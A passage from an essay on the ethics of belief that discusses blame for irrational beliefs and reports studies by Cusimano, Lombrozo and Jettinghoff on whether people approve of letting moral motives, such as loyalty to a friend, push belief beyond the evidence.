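People may also overestimate how well thinking corrects irrational beliefs. The captain's belief comes to him spontaneously, and he has no stated reason to want it. Martin has read the test results many times, but his wish affects how he reads them. Someone who assumes that a little thought would dispel an irrational belief will probably conclude that Martin hasn't really thought about his, and will wrongly blame him for laziness.

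Smith and Hieronymi have a better reply available, that people can be right to blame someone even if they are wrong about what justifies the blame. Sailors were right to eat lemons to prevent scurvy, even if they thought the acid prevented it. Hieronymi's argument starts from what it is to believe something, and Smith's from what we ask of a person when we criticize them, so neither depends entirely on what most people assume about control.

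It is unclear whether people would still blame irrational believers if they learned that nobody can change a belief just by deciding to. The woman whose friend suspected her of stealing from him only because she was short of money would probably still want an apology, even if she were convinced that he could not have dropped the suspicion at will. If most people are like her, their blame doesn't rest on a mistake about control. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about how they would react, and the correlation between control and responsibility gives some reason to doubt it. Researchers could test it by explaining to participants why nobody could earn Alston's $500 million before asking them about blame.

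If the blame did fade, Smith could still say that people ought to keep blaming each other and that their practice needs correcting. That position is respectable, but Smith could then no longer cite the practice as support. Levy could just as easily argue for the opposite correction, that people should blame others less when they learn how little control those others have.

### What a friend ought to believe

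Most people say they value evidence. In one survey, 78% agreed with statements to this effect, for example that it is important to them to be able to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) tested whether people apply this standard when morality seems to favour a different belief than the evidence does.

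In one of the stories, Adam and John grew up on the same block, went to the same schools and helped each other through hard times. They now attend colleges on opposite sides of the country, but they talk on the phone a couple of times a month and still think of each other as close friends. A few months into their first year, a mutual friend tells Adam that campus police have found a small bag of cocaine in John's room and are investigating him. John admits that it looks bad but says the cocaine isn't his, and he asks Adam to believe him because he needs someone on his side. They smoked marijuana together in high school, but Adam has never seen John use hard drugs.

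Over the next few days Adam learns that John has no roommate, that people have seen him with known drug dealers off campus, and that he has been missing classes since the semester began. No one will settle the case for a couple of months, and Adam wonders what to believe.

In the first study, 839 American adults each read one of six such stories. They imagined an advanced AI that had scanned the main character's brain and had all of that person's information, and estimated the probability it would assign to the better outcome (in the story about John, that he is innocent). They then said what probability the main character ought to assign. The table gives the average answers and the share of participants who recommended a higher probability than any they had called consistent with the character's evidence.

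| What the belief is about | Best estimate from the evidence | What the person ought to believe | Share recommending a belief beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is innocent of drug possession | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| One's own new marriage will last | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| One's husband will survive a rare cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
| A badly behaved pupil will behave well tomorrow | 17% | 25% | 13% |
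| A Black man in an area with many gang members is not dangerous | 30% | 39% | 14% |
| A woman in a mostly male dental practice is a surgeon | 30% | 31% | 8% |

Across all six stories, the average was 31% for what the evidence supported and 41% for what the person ought to believe. Only the surgeon story showed no significant difference between the two.

Morality might have this effect by lowering the amount of evidence that a belief needs, which is one of two possibilities that Cusimano and Lombrozo distinguish. Participants thought that the AI could put the chance of John's innocence as high as 58% and still be consistent with the evidence, but that Adam could go up to 67% on the same evidence. Across all the stories the difference was smaller, at 50% for the AI and 54% for the person. Participants allowed no such difference in the most pessimistic estimates, so they were not just allowing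 people a wider range of estimates than machines.

Morality might also justify a belief by itself, even when the evidence doesn't. The participants in the last column of the table, 17% of the whole sample, seem to have thought so, because they recommended a belief that by their own account went beyond the evidence.

The second study, with 1,021 people, compared Adam with Jasmine, who grew up with both men but has lost touch with them. Adam tells her everything he knows. If both come to believe that John is innocent, Adam does so out of loyalty and Jasmine because she hates to think of anyone getting involved in drugs. Across four such stories, participants found the hopeful belief more justified and permissible in the person with a moral reason than in the person with a mere preference (5.02 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). They also thought the first person's evidence came closer to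 being sufficient (3.87 against 3.37). When both characters followed the evidence instead, participants rated the one who had set aside a moral reason as slightly less justified (5.04 against 5.30). These effects are modest, with the first difference in justification accounting for about 5% of the variation in ratings and the second for about 1%.

A third study tested whether participants had assumed that a close friend knows something he can't put into words. It described Brian, a 19-year-old newlywed who learns that 70% of marriages like his end in divorce within five years, and his friend Patrick, who knows everything Brian knows. Of 233 participants, Cusimano and Lombrozo kept the 142 who gave nearly the same estimate of the chance of divorce from each man's evidence, just under 60%. These participants still thought Brian more justified in believing that the chance was zero than in believing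 that it was 70% (5.24 against 4.05, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation). Their ratings of Patrick did not differ significantly between the two beliefs.

A newlywed who says there is no chance of divorce may be making a promise more than a prediction, and his confidence might help the marriage last. Adam's case is less ambiguous because his belief can't affect whether the cocaine was John's, but in that case participants moved only five points away from the evidence.

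### People who approve of their own bias

Cusimano warned in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial* that these studies measure what people approve of, not how they reason. Someone might want a friend's beliefs to be loyal but their own to be strictly accurate. In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) asked people directly about motivated reasoning, and many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals guide their factual beliefs. Psychologists have usually assumed that people disapprove of such reasoning and therefore have to hide it from themselves. Jettinghoff also found a link between approval and reasoning, as those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias and those who disapproved did not.

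People who disapproved of irrational belief were still swayed by some motives. In two further experiments, participants who claimed to care only about evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral motive to accept its conclusion.

If this is right, some motivated believers are not self-deceived in the usual sense. They can't say it never occurred to them that a wish might affect their beliefs, since they think it may. But they could say they saw nothing wrong with it, and Rosen and Zimmerman think this kind of ignorance often excuses.

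### Whether a theory may correct the practice

Piovarchy and others describe epistemic blame as a practice that teaches people to respond to evidence. But ordinary people don't seem to consistently expect this of others. For example, if the evidence suggested that Adam's friend was guilty, they would still think worse of Adam for concluding that he was.

People still use evidence as a standard for belief, however. In the first study, their recommendations were on average much closer to the evidence than to complete optimism. In the second, they rated beliefs that followed the evidence as more justified overall than hopeful ones (5.17 against 4.68), and they found a belief less justified when they thought the evidence for it was less sufficient.

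A defender of epistemic norms can also say that asking what Adam ought to believe conflates whether the evidence supports a belief with whether he has reason to make himself hold it. Schmidt allows that kindness can be a reason to make oneself believe something without evidence, but denies that this rules out epistemic blame for the belief. Participants who recommended a belief that went beyond the evidence drew much the same distinction, because they saw that the evidence didn't support it and thought something else mattered more.

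This doesn't explain why others thought that the same evidence supported more for Adam than for the AI. Basu and Schroeder could welcome that result, since they think a belief that might wrong someone needs more evidence. But they were concerned with when a person may think badly of someone. The claim that Adam may be *more* confident of John's innocence than his evidence supports goes further, and people who accept it seem mistaken. Loyalty may be a reason for Adam to wait for the verdict, but it isn't evidence about whose cocaine it was.

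Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (2021), suggest using philosophy to distinguish cases in which everyday approval of bias is justified from those in which it needs correcting. A correction is more convincing if it appeals to something people already accept. In the newlywed study, for example, participants thought that pessimism would make it harder for Brian to behave as a husband should. The more they thought this of him compared with Patrick, the stronger they judged his special obligation to be optimistic. They also rated how wrong it would be for Brian to be secretly pessimistic if he could act in every way like an optimist. The average rating was 3.15 out of 7, below the midpoint of the scale.

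When people want someone to believe in a friend's innocence, much of what they want may be loyal behaviour. Adam can phone John every day, help him find a lawyer and refuse to gossip about him while thinking that he is probably guilty. If people saw that Adam could do all this, they might stop asking him to believe more than his evidence supports. Until then, he has some excuse if he gives in to their pressure. If John is found guilty, it would be unfair for the friends who told Adam to trust him to blame Adam for having done so.
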